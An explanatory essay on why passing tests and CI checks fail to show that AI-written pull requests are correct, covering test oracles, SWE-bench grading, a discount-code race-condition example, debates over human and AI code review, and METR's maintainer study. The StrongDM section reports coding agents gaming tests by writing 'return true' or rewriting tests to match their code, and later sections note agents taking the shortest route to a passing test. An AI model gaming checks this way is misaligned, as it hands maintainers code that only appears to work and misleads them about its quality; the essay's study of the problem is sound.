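# Why passing tests and CI checks does not show that an AI-written pull request is correct

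## What tests and CI checks establish about a pull request

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, which holds a software project's files and their history. Other people can review the change before it becomes part of the project. The line changes in a pull request are called its patch. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, accepts the pull request by merging it, or rejects it. Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and style-checks each proposed change.

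AI coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands with little supervision, now open many pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests on GitHub, of which maintainers merged 71.48%. Most of the merged ones had few or no failed checks, and the unmerged ones tended to have more. Passing the checks is therefore associated with acceptance, but whether it is also associated with correctness depends on what the checks do and what "correct" means for the change.

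### From a patch to a green mark

Take an invented web shop, written in Python, that issues discount codes. A user reports that codes never run out, and that the shop counts a code typed in small letters as a different code. A developer hands the report to an agent, which rewrites one function and adds another:

```python
def _clean(code):
    return code.strip().upper()

def redeem(code, dry_run=False):
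    key = _clean(code)
    if uses[key] >= limit[key]:
        return False
    if not dry_run:
        uses[key] += 1
    return True
```

The table `uses` holds the number of times customers have redeemed each code, and `limit` holds the number of times they are allowed to redeem it. Both return 0 for a missing code. The agent also writes two tests. The first sets a limit of 1, redeems the code twice, and expects `True` and then `False`. The second does the same, but its second attempt uses the code in lowercase with a stray space.

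An agent usually runs such tests before anyone else sees the patch. For example, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that the agent works on a separate branch in its own temporary environment, where it can run tests and linters. If an agent keeps revising until the tests pass, the same tests are almost certain to pass again in CI, so that result adds little information. By default, CI does not run on Copilot's changes until a person approves it, because CI jobs can have access to a project's secrets (GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes the procedure).

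The build first fetches the libraries the program needs and, in languages with a compiler, translates the source code, which exposes many mismatches between parts of the program. Python has no comparable step, so a successful build of the shop's code shows little more than that the package installs. A linter then checks the source code, without running it, for departures from the project's style and for known bad habits such as unused variables. The patch above has neither problem, so it passes the linter.

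Unit tests run single functions on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Integration tests run several parts together. In the shop, one integration test starts the web server with a small database, places an order with a discount code and checks the price. Google (2010) separated the two kinds partly by what a test may use. Its small tests, which correspond to unit tests, may not use a network, a database or more than one thread (a sequence of steps that a computer can carry out alongside others). Its medium tests, often integration tests, may use several threads. Google's *Larger Testing* keeps the one-thread rule for small tests. A unit test under that rule cannot expose a fault that needs two threads, but an integration test can if the threads happen to run in a harmful order during the test.

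Each job then reports a conclusion, and the pull request page combines these into a green or red mark. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of how developers use agents, counts CI as successful only if every check concluded with "success". GitHub's rule for merging is looser. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a job that CI skipped reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the project requires that job. Anyone with write permission to the repository can also set the state of a check by hand. Reviewers therefore first need to find out which checks ran. If all the tests ran and passed, GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes the change as "ready to be reviewed by a team member or merged", but the green mark does not show whether it is wise to merge without that review.

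### What follows from a pass

A program's output depends on its input, its environment (the operating system, library versions and database contents), and the order in which its threads execute their steps, called an interleaving. Each test runs the program on one input, in one environment, under one interleaving that the test's author usually did not choose. If the suite passes, the program produced the expected output in those runs. The program is correct only if its output is right for every permitted combination of input, environment and interleaving. A finite set of passing tests does not establish this unless it covers every combination or some further argument covers the rest.

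In the classic statement of this limit, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that tests can reveal that a program has bugs but can never prove that it has none. He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

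Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them, and that tests do establish whether the function is correct for the inputs they try. Dijkstra's multiplier has finitely many inputs, but trying them all would take too long. His more useful conclusion was that testing fails to demonstrate correctness only while the tester treats the program as a black box. Someone who examines its structure can reason about all inputs at once. The two tests do not establish that `redeem` works in a single thread, but a reader can establish it by checking both cases. If the recorded uses have reached the limit, the function refuses; otherwise, it adds one.

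A software team has good reason to run tests all the same. *Continuous Integration* (2024), a guide to the practice that dates back to 2001, grants that tests do not prove the absence of bugs and replies that imperfect tests, run often, beat perfect ones that nobody writes. It also offers a way to judge a suite. Imagine an imp who can make small changes to the program but cannot touch the tests. In a sound suite, any damage the imp does turns some test red. (Mutation testing automates the idea.)

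The shop's test suite can show a green mark even when the code is wrong. If the plus sign were deleted from `uses[key] += 1`, the line would always set the count to 1. Both of the agent's tests would still pass, because both use a limit of 1. But a code with a limit of 2 or more would never run out, which is the fault the user originally reported. The agent's patch does not contain this error.

The environment also limits what a pass shows. A sample CI file in GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* builds and tests a program on one kind of Linux machine under three versions of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, so a pass is evidence about those three combinations. It is harder to tell which interleavings (the orders in which concurrent operations run) a pass covers, because the CI file does not list them. Running the suite again repeats the inputs but may produce different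 interleavings, so a test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the code.

### The test oracle and the specification

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed output is right. In the agent's first test, the oracle is the pair of expected values, `True` and `False`. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle D as a partial function that returns true or false for some sequences of test actions and responses and gives no answer for others. They compare D with the ground truth G, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but that nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)).

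A wrong patch can pass its tests in two ways. The oracle may be unsound because the expected value in a test is wrong, or the oracle may be sound but no test uses an input on which the program fails. Adding tests can cover the missing inputs, but it doesn't correct a wrong expected value. An agent that writes both the code and its tests risks getting the expected values wrong, since one misreading of the task can affect both the program and those values.

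G depends on a specification, meaning what the software should do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Practitioners "do not often write specifications at all", as Barr and colleagues put it, so the last source of the right answer is a person who knows the informal expectations and norms. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a system, because one engineer's may not match another's. In the shop, the bug report does not cover whether a customer who cancels an order can use the code again, and two developers might answer differently without either having misread anything. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* points out that agents start with no knowledge of a team's past incidents or of operating constraints not recorded in the repository.

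### How SWE-bench turns tests into a score

Benchmarks for coding agents also use tests to produce a score. The best known is *SWE-bench*, and many later benchmarks follow its design. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept the 2,294 cases in which everything installed and at least one test went from failing to passing.

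Each task splits the original pull request in two. The human-written change to the program is the golden patch, and the changes to the tests form the test patch. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and does not see the test patch. To grade an answer, the benchmark's software restores the old code, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the test files that the test patch touched. It then consults two lists:

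- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch breaks something that worked.

A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still uses this all-or-nothing rule. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the issue is resolved.

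SWE-bench Verified's grading is weaker than ordinary CI in one respect. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the benchmark runs only the tests in the files of the test patch, so a submitted patch can break a distant part of the project and still count as a solution. They add that even the full suite might miss newly introduced bugs. The grade also ignores the form of the patch, so a six-line patch and a six-hundred-line patch with the same test results get the same score.

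The grader also rejects some good work, so a failing result can be as hard to interpret as a passing one. In 2024, OpenAI helped engineers screen the original tasks for such faults, which produced a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those tasks, which still found material flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task's tests, for example, import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working fix that used another name would fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of task. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently,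 so these percentages are not estimates for all 500.

Test results also depend on the environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs in a bare Linux container without network access. The group leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, including some whose tests need a network, because they do not run reliably there.

### Three properties of a patch

"Correct" can stand for at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

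A program is correct in the narrowest sense if it does what the specification requires for every permitted input when it runs in one thread with nothing else running at the same time. Ordinary tests and SWE-bench scores are most directly relevant to this kind of correctness.

Correct behaviour under every interleaving of threads is a stronger property than correct behaviour in one thread, because it includes the case where a thread runs alone. The two are equivalent for a program that only ever has one thread, but the shop's web server handles orders from several customers at once.

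A change is mergeable if its behaviour and form are good enough for a maintainer to accept. A mergeable change may still lack the other properties, because maintainers sometimes merge code with bugs they have not noticed or are willing to tolerate. They may also reasonably refuse code that works perfectly, so having the other properties does not make a change mergeable.

The agent's patch to `redeem` behaves correctly in one thread and has neither of the other properties. Suppose a code has a limit of 1 and two customers submit it at the same moment:

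| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Recorded uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares 0 with the limit of 1 and goes on | | 0 |
| 2 | | compares 0 with the limit of 1 and goes on | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1 and returns `True` | | 1 |
| 4 | | adds 1 and returns `True` | 2 |

The comparison and the addition have to happen together, but the patch doesn't stop another thread from running between them, so both customers get the discount. The agent's tests call the function twice in a row, so the two calls never overlap.

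Suppose the shop already has a function in another file, `normalize_code`, that does exactly what `_clean` does. Nobody asked for `dry_run` either, an option to check a code without using it up. Changes beyond what the task required are called scope creep. A maintainer could object to merging both additions, even though neither makes the program do anything wrong today. Duplicated code and scope creep are usually like this, so they count against merging a change but shouldn't be listed as bugs that the tests missed.

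They can turn into bugs later. Suppose the shop decides a year later to ignore hyphens in codes. A developer changes `normalize_code`, which the shop uses to store new codes, but does not know that `_clean` exists. The shop now stores SPRING-10 as SPRING10. When a customer types the code with its hyphen, `redeem` looks up SPRING-10, finds a limit of 0 and refuses a valid discount.

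## Four views on what must be added to a passing check

Few people who work with coding agents claim that passing checks prove a pull request correct. Even developers who no longer read their code have found ordinary tests too weak. They disagree about what to add to those tests. The discount-code patch is useful for comparing the proposals because it passes its tests despite having a concurrency fault, a duplicate function and an unrequested option.

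### Test behaviour harder and leave the code unread

In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software for managing access to computer systems, set up a three-person team in which no person was allowed to write or review code. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then began to take shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code.

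The team therefore moved from tests to what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes a user doing something from start to finish, and the team often keeps it outside the repository, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some data to test a model on examples it was not trained on. A language model judges the results. The team then estimates "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep revising until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing.

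To run scenarios in bulk, the team built working replicas of six outside services its product depends on, including Slack and Google Drive. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the resulting code to the weights of a machine-learning model, because people judge both only by their external behavior.

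Scenarios kept from the agents reduce the risk that one misreading of the task affects both the code and its tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but very effective, in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on the models, which worries Willison. He finds the method far less interesting at $20,000 a month.

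Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that if the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, the two may share blind spots, and more scenarios will not fully remove that risk. A model acting as judge is a test oracle, and it can be wrong. An average also hides rare faults. If two customers collide in one run out of 100,000, satisfaction can be 99.999% while the shop gives away discounts. A scenario could expose that fault if it included simultaneous customers and the threads happened to collide. The duplicate function `_clean` would not show up in any scenario, because the shop behaves the same with or without it. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so his account is evidence that a team can work this way but much weaker evidence that the software is sound.

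Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a narrower example, a parser whose code he rarely reads. It breaks shell commands into their parts so that an AI assistant can tell which ones a user has already approved. A mistake could let the assistant run a command that nobody approved. Stannard relies on thousands of sample commands with expected results, many drawn from real use. They all run in under a minute, and failures found later are added. He says this works because the parser has a narrow purpose, is easy to verify and gives quick feedback, and he thinks most projects lack these advantages. He still advises reading most AI-written code.

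Others would move the human check earlier. Ankit Jain, who sells tools to engineering teams, proposes in the Latent Space guest post *How to Kill the Code Review* that people approve the specification and acceptance criteria before an agent starts. Criteria written afterwards tend to confirm whatever the agent built. He cites data from over 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose 91%. His proposal depends on people writing down what matters. In the shop, someone would have had to specify that two customers cannot both take the last use of a code, and the person who reported the bug never thought of that.

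### Let AI reviewers read first and make one person answerable

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm now involve AI. He maintains the seven-year-old library, which displays command-line terminals, and is mostly glad of these contributions. He found that the early AI fixes patched over symptoms, but over the past year they have become roughly right. He also learns from each one that a real user hit a real problem, which he considers a better guide than his own wish list.

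He still sees agents take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. So before he reads a patch line by line, he runs two AI reviews, one in Claude and one in ChatGPT. The Claude command starts several agents in parallel, each looking for a different kind of mistake. He says the reviews routinely find design flaws, rare side effects and changes that would break other people's programs, some of which would take him hours to trace by hand. He passes the findings to the contributor, or fixes the patch himself if the contributor has disappeared. He decides himself whether to merge, because the people who depend on SwiftTerm trust him to do so.

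De Icaza also objects to judging a patch by its origin. Godot, a large open-source game engine, rejected a small bug fix of his after he disclosed that he had used AI, although his team had already tested the fix in production. The team keeps 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of the engine. He argues that rules like Godot's penalise honest contributors and keep good fixes out of shared projects. He would ask whether the contributor understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it. He has little patience for contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and paste back the reply without understanding the code's quirks or race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events).

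Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, put a similar principle to a vote in August 2026. Its developers rejected a ban on AI and made contributors responsible for reviewing, testing and fixing whatever a model produces, as Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*. Only about 130 of roughly 1,000 eligible developers voted, so the result is weak evidence of what most of them think.

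Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, wants a person to own each decision to ship but no longer recommends reading every line. He discloses that he helps build a coding tool. He cites figures from Anthropic, which runs an automated reviewer on nearly every pull request. Its engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. In a retrospective analysis, however, the company found that automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. A reviewer's comments can therefore be almost always correct even if it misses most of the bugs that cause incidents. But those bugs had reached production despite the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain.

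Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, would go further and drop mandatory human review for most changes. He argues that people cannot find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as agents get faster. He would have an independent agent review each change and show a person a summary. People would step in if the agents reported uncertainty or the risk was high, and would keep control of new architecture and regulated code.

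His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He relies partly on SWE-bench scores, which count patches that pass tests and so cannot show whether an agent notices what tests miss. A comparison of agents and human reviewers on changes with known defects would settle the matter, but he leaves it to future research, along with the question of whether models from one family miss the same defects.

Companies can already adopt something close to his proposal. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot approve pull requests, and its approval then counts toward the number a repository requires (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, such as documentation. In November, Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, whose agents review code, fix pull requests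 and approve them under set policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*).

### Keep the judgement of people who know the system

AI reviewers could catch the shop's duplicate function, because they read the code. It is less clear that they could judge whether a change is worth making at all. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees plenty of AI-written code that is "correct" only in a narrow sense. It may address the wrong problem, address a problem nobody has, or hide a symptom without fixing the cause. He acknowledges that people often write such code too.

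Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine. Several contributors sent patches that each handled one more special case and introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped the series and began to design a general solution. A reviewer who saw only one of those patches, with its tests passing, might reasonably have approved it.

People with that knowledge have little time. Opening a pull request used to take substantial effort, so Lamb saw one as evidence of commitment and reviewed it carefully in return. An agent can now produce one from a short prompt, so writing a change takes far less effort than reviewing it. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests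 at a time and declines pull requests from agents working without meaningful human oversight.

In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) said he would first review pull requests from people who use the software, previous contributors, authors whose changes another contributor has approved, and established accounts. He admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record. But treating every pull request equally had left regular contributors waiting for weeks and slowed larger projects.

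Lamb finds AI reviews useful and does not object to de Icaza's habit of running them first. But he does object when maintainers approve a change seemingly because a coding agent approved it, and he now reviews approved pull requests before they are merged, asking for changes or clearer explanations. De Icaza concedes that his own kind of review is hard to scale when a few maintainers are already overworked.

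Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, describes the same shortage on the same project. In one day he received three AI-written pull requests for a single problem, and he could have given the issue to an agent himself. He warns that the issue may be wrong, especially if an agent wrote it, and he distrusts even the issues his own agents filed. He therefore asks contributors to find out why the software misbehaves before they request a fix. His warning also applies to Jain's plan, because the wrong change would pass acceptance criteria drawn from a mistaken issue.

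Some developers hold themselves to the standard that Lamb and Saucer ask of contributors. Willison's *Anti-patterns* tells developers not to submit code they have not reviewed, and suggests attaching notes on how they tested it by hand. Matteo Collina, who works on the JavaScript system Node.js, reviews every change he ships. In his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, he describes asking whether a security patch is "the right fix, or just a fix".

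*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Human reviewers therefore accept bad suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and overlook omissions, such as a missing test. Spinellis asks reviewers to be more vigilant, while Monperrus would treat this weakness as a reason to stop relying on reviewers. The objection weakens Lamb's argument less, because Lamb relies on reviewers mainly to judge whether a change makes sense in the system as a whole. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft that supports this role for reviewers. Only 14% of the 570 review comments in the study concerned defects, and the rest included shared context and better approaches.

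Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, agrees that such judgement matters but thinks a pull request is too late for it. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she proposes that teams design together before anyone writes code, and keep human review for risky or unfamiliar changes. "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs," she writes, where a diff is the list of changed lines. Her approach suits a company whose engineers can meet beforehand, but is less useful to DataFusion, which receives many patches from strangers.

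### Write maintainers' standards into automated graders

If expert attention is scarce, one response is to record what experts know in checks that run without them. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark on this idea. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct behaviour is now the minimum, and that a benchmark should measure whether a maintainer would merge the change. Open-source maintainers write the grading rules for tasks in their own projects. Some rules are blocker criteria, and a change that fails one of these would not be merged. Tomer Nosrati, who leads the Celery project and helped with the benchmark, says FrontierCode grades like a tech lead, while other benchmarks grade like a CI system.

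The case for such graders is that people give agents short, informal instructions and expect them to respect constraints that nobody wrote down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives examples such as reusing existing abstractions, following the repository's conventions, and writing tests that catch real bugs. A grader that enforces the first of these could reject `_clean` even though every behavioural test passes.

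Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such rules is inherently subjective. It also takes more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. That makes sense for a benchmark that will grade many models, but no project could spend that long on each incoming pull request. For everyday use, projects need rules they can reuse from one change to the next.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried this on a working product. The company's Codex agent wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code over five months, with human review optional. The team's own linters enforce naming, file sizes and which parts of the program may depend on which, and their error messages include instructions for fixing violations. But Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then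 wrote more rules, such as a preference for shared utilities over one-off helpers like `_clean`. Agents now search regularly for violations and open small pull requests to fix them, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The OpenAI team does not require code to suit human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and readable by future agents. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how the design of such a system holds up over years. A commentary on his post, also titled *Harness Engineering* and published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, welcomes the attempt to make developers' experience explicit but warns that it "can only go so far". Someone has to recognise a kind of mistake before anyone can write a rule against it.

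### The factual questions that divide them

The disagreement comes partly from different circumstances. StrongDM can pay for more checking, while DataFusion depends on reviewers with limited time. Osmani adds that a team can stop reading sooner if failures are easy to undo. But the positions also rest on different expectations about four factual questions.

What must be added to a passing check depends partly on how often patches that pass their tests are bad. If one in a hundred were bad, reading every change closely would take a great deal of expert time for each bad patch stopped. If one in three were bad, merging every patch that passes would soon fill a project with bad code. The type of fault also matters, because better test scenarios can catch wrong behaviour but not working code that a maintainer would still refuse.

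Another question is how much trouble duplicated code and extra features cause when agents also do the maintenance. An agent that searches the whole repository before each edit might update both `normalize_code` and `_clean`, and the copy would do little harm. If it missed one, the software would reject customers' valid codes. OpenAI's engineers spent Fridays cleaning up, which suggests that the trouble can be large, although the team later handed much of that work to agents.

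Concurrency matters most to people who want to avoid reading the code. If tools can systematically search thread interleavings, a team could find the double discount without anyone reading `redeem`. Without such tools, a person or a model has to read the code and notice that another thread can run between the comparison and the addition.

The last question is whether AI review can replace expert review. Acceptance rates for an AI reviewer's comments are not enough to tell, because they leave out the problems the reviewer missed. A better test would be to plant known defects, then count how many the reviewer finds and how many both the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code miss. Even this test would not fully address Lamb's objection, because a change that nobody needs may have no defects.

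## What maintainers decide about AI patches that pass tests

Much of the disagreement over what to require beyond a passing check depends on how often patches that pass are still bad. The most direct evidence is *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked maintainers whether they would merge AI patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and they would have merged well under half. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged, so the raw acceptance rate for AI patches needs careful interpretation.

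### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier benchmark runs with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the older version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files, which nobody had told the agents to delete, but made no other changes.

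Each patch became a pull request in a private copy of the project, set back to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, giving a main reason for the request. They also estimated how far, from 0 to 100%, the patch had come towards being mergeable. Because several models had attempted each task, METR sent the patches out in waves, with no task appearing twice in one wave. METR later checked and found no sign that seeing a task again made the maintainers harsher or more lenient.

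The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written golden patches, mixed in with the AI patches. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which ones, or that the projects had already accepted those patches. The blinding was imperfect, because someone who has worked on pytest for years may recognise an old change, and AI-written code often has a style that reviewers can identify.

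METR gives the number of AI patches as 296, which is easy to misread as the number that passed the tests. Its counts of passing patches for the five models are 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63, which add up to 265. The other 31 appear to be patches that failed the automated grader and that maintainers reviewed as a side check. (The counts do not all fit together: the check for ordering effects used 329 passing patches, while 265 AI patches and 47 golden ones make 312.)

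The side check matters because METR otherwise assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. The sample was not random, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that faulty tests were common among harder tasks. Still, correcting for this one-in-27 rate changed METR's results little.

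### The human baseline and the gap

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, even though all of them had been merged before. On average, they rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Many of the rejections therefore seem to concern final details on which maintainers disagree with each other or with the person who originally merged the change.

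METR divides the share of a model's patches that maintainers would merge by the human baseline of 68%. Without this adjustment, every refusal of an AI patch would look like a failure of the AI. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The automated grader's scores are not adjusted, because every golden patch passes the tests.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, with a standard error of 2.7, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together are enough to recover the averages behind them. Let *g* be the average percentage of tasks on which a model passed the grader, and *m* the percentage on which the maintainers also accepted its patch. Then:

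- *g* − *m* = 34.9
- *g* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives *m* ≈ 23 and *g* ≈ 58. Out of 100 tasks, a typical model in this group passed the tests on about 58 and would have had its patch merged on about 23. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the golden patches. Dividing 40 by the baseline of 68 gives a little under 60%, so after this adjustment slightly more than 40% of the passing patches fell short. METR's summary rounds this to "roughly half".

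The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 golden patches. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would vary from about 15 to 29 points. The gap would disappear only if the true acceptance rate for golden patches were close to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the data.

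The adjustment also treats the refusals of golden patches as noise that affects AI patches equally. Some of those refusals may have been justified, for example because a project's standards had risen since the merge. In that case, the adjusted score compares AI patches with imperfect human work, and the unadjusted score better reflects what these four people would have merged. News readers can easily miss the distinction. The Decoder's headline, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, mentions only the refusals of AI code, though the article also gives the 68%.

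### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. "Core functionality" means the patch does not resolve the issue or has bugs. "Breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. "Code quality" covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards. A small number of refusals have no recorded reason. In the discount-code example, letting two customers take the last use of a code would fall under core functionality, and the duplicate function `_clean` would fall under code quality.

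All of these reasons occurred among patches that had passed the tests, so better behavioural tests alone would not have satisfied the maintainers. But some of the passing patches did not fix the issue, so the problems were not limited to untidy code.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

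METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, reported a similar result on larger tasks. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The issues had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. METR staff, not the maintainers, reviewed 15 of the pull requests and judged none of them mergeable as they stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one was functionally wrong. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing pull request, about a third of the time the whole task had taken, so the agent had often done a good part of the work even when its pull request was not mergeable.

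### Whether the gap is growing

METR also asked whether maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores. In its main estimate, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. The table shows how both findings change with the choice of data. A positive number in the last column means the grader's scores rose faster than acceptance.

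| Patches compared | Gap between grader and maintainers, in points (standard error) | Difference in yearly gain, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted for the baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
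| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row. The trend depends heavily on which models and projects are in the sample, and it reverses in scikit-learn. The size of the gap also varies a lot. One person reviewed all the pytest patches and another reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so we can't tell how much of that variation comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

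Five models are too few to say much about a trend. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits several curves to METR's merge rates and finds that a flat line has the lowest error (a Brier score of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a gentle rise). It concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, which goes well beyond the data. One commenter pointed out that the sample mixes mid-range models with flagships. Models can also improve while the merge rate stays flat, as the step to Claude Opus 4 shows, if patches that used to fail the tests now need only tidying.

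METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the grader judged the patches and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar length of time, so METR had to extrapolate to get these figures, and it draws no conclusion from them about the rate of progress. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argues that even a tenfold gap will close quickly if capabilities double every three to six months.

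### How far the result carries

The study differed from ordinary review in several ways, some favouring the AI patches and others the human ones. The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas the golden patches were final versions that people had been able to revise before merging. This probably makes the AI patches look worse than they would in practice. METR says that it is not claiming a limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting might resolve many of the complaints about code quality.

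METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. A real project might well have refused some of the accepted patches for lacking tests. The maintainers also worked without CI, which would not run on such old versions of the code. They knew the patches had passed an automated grader but could not run the tests or a linter themselves.

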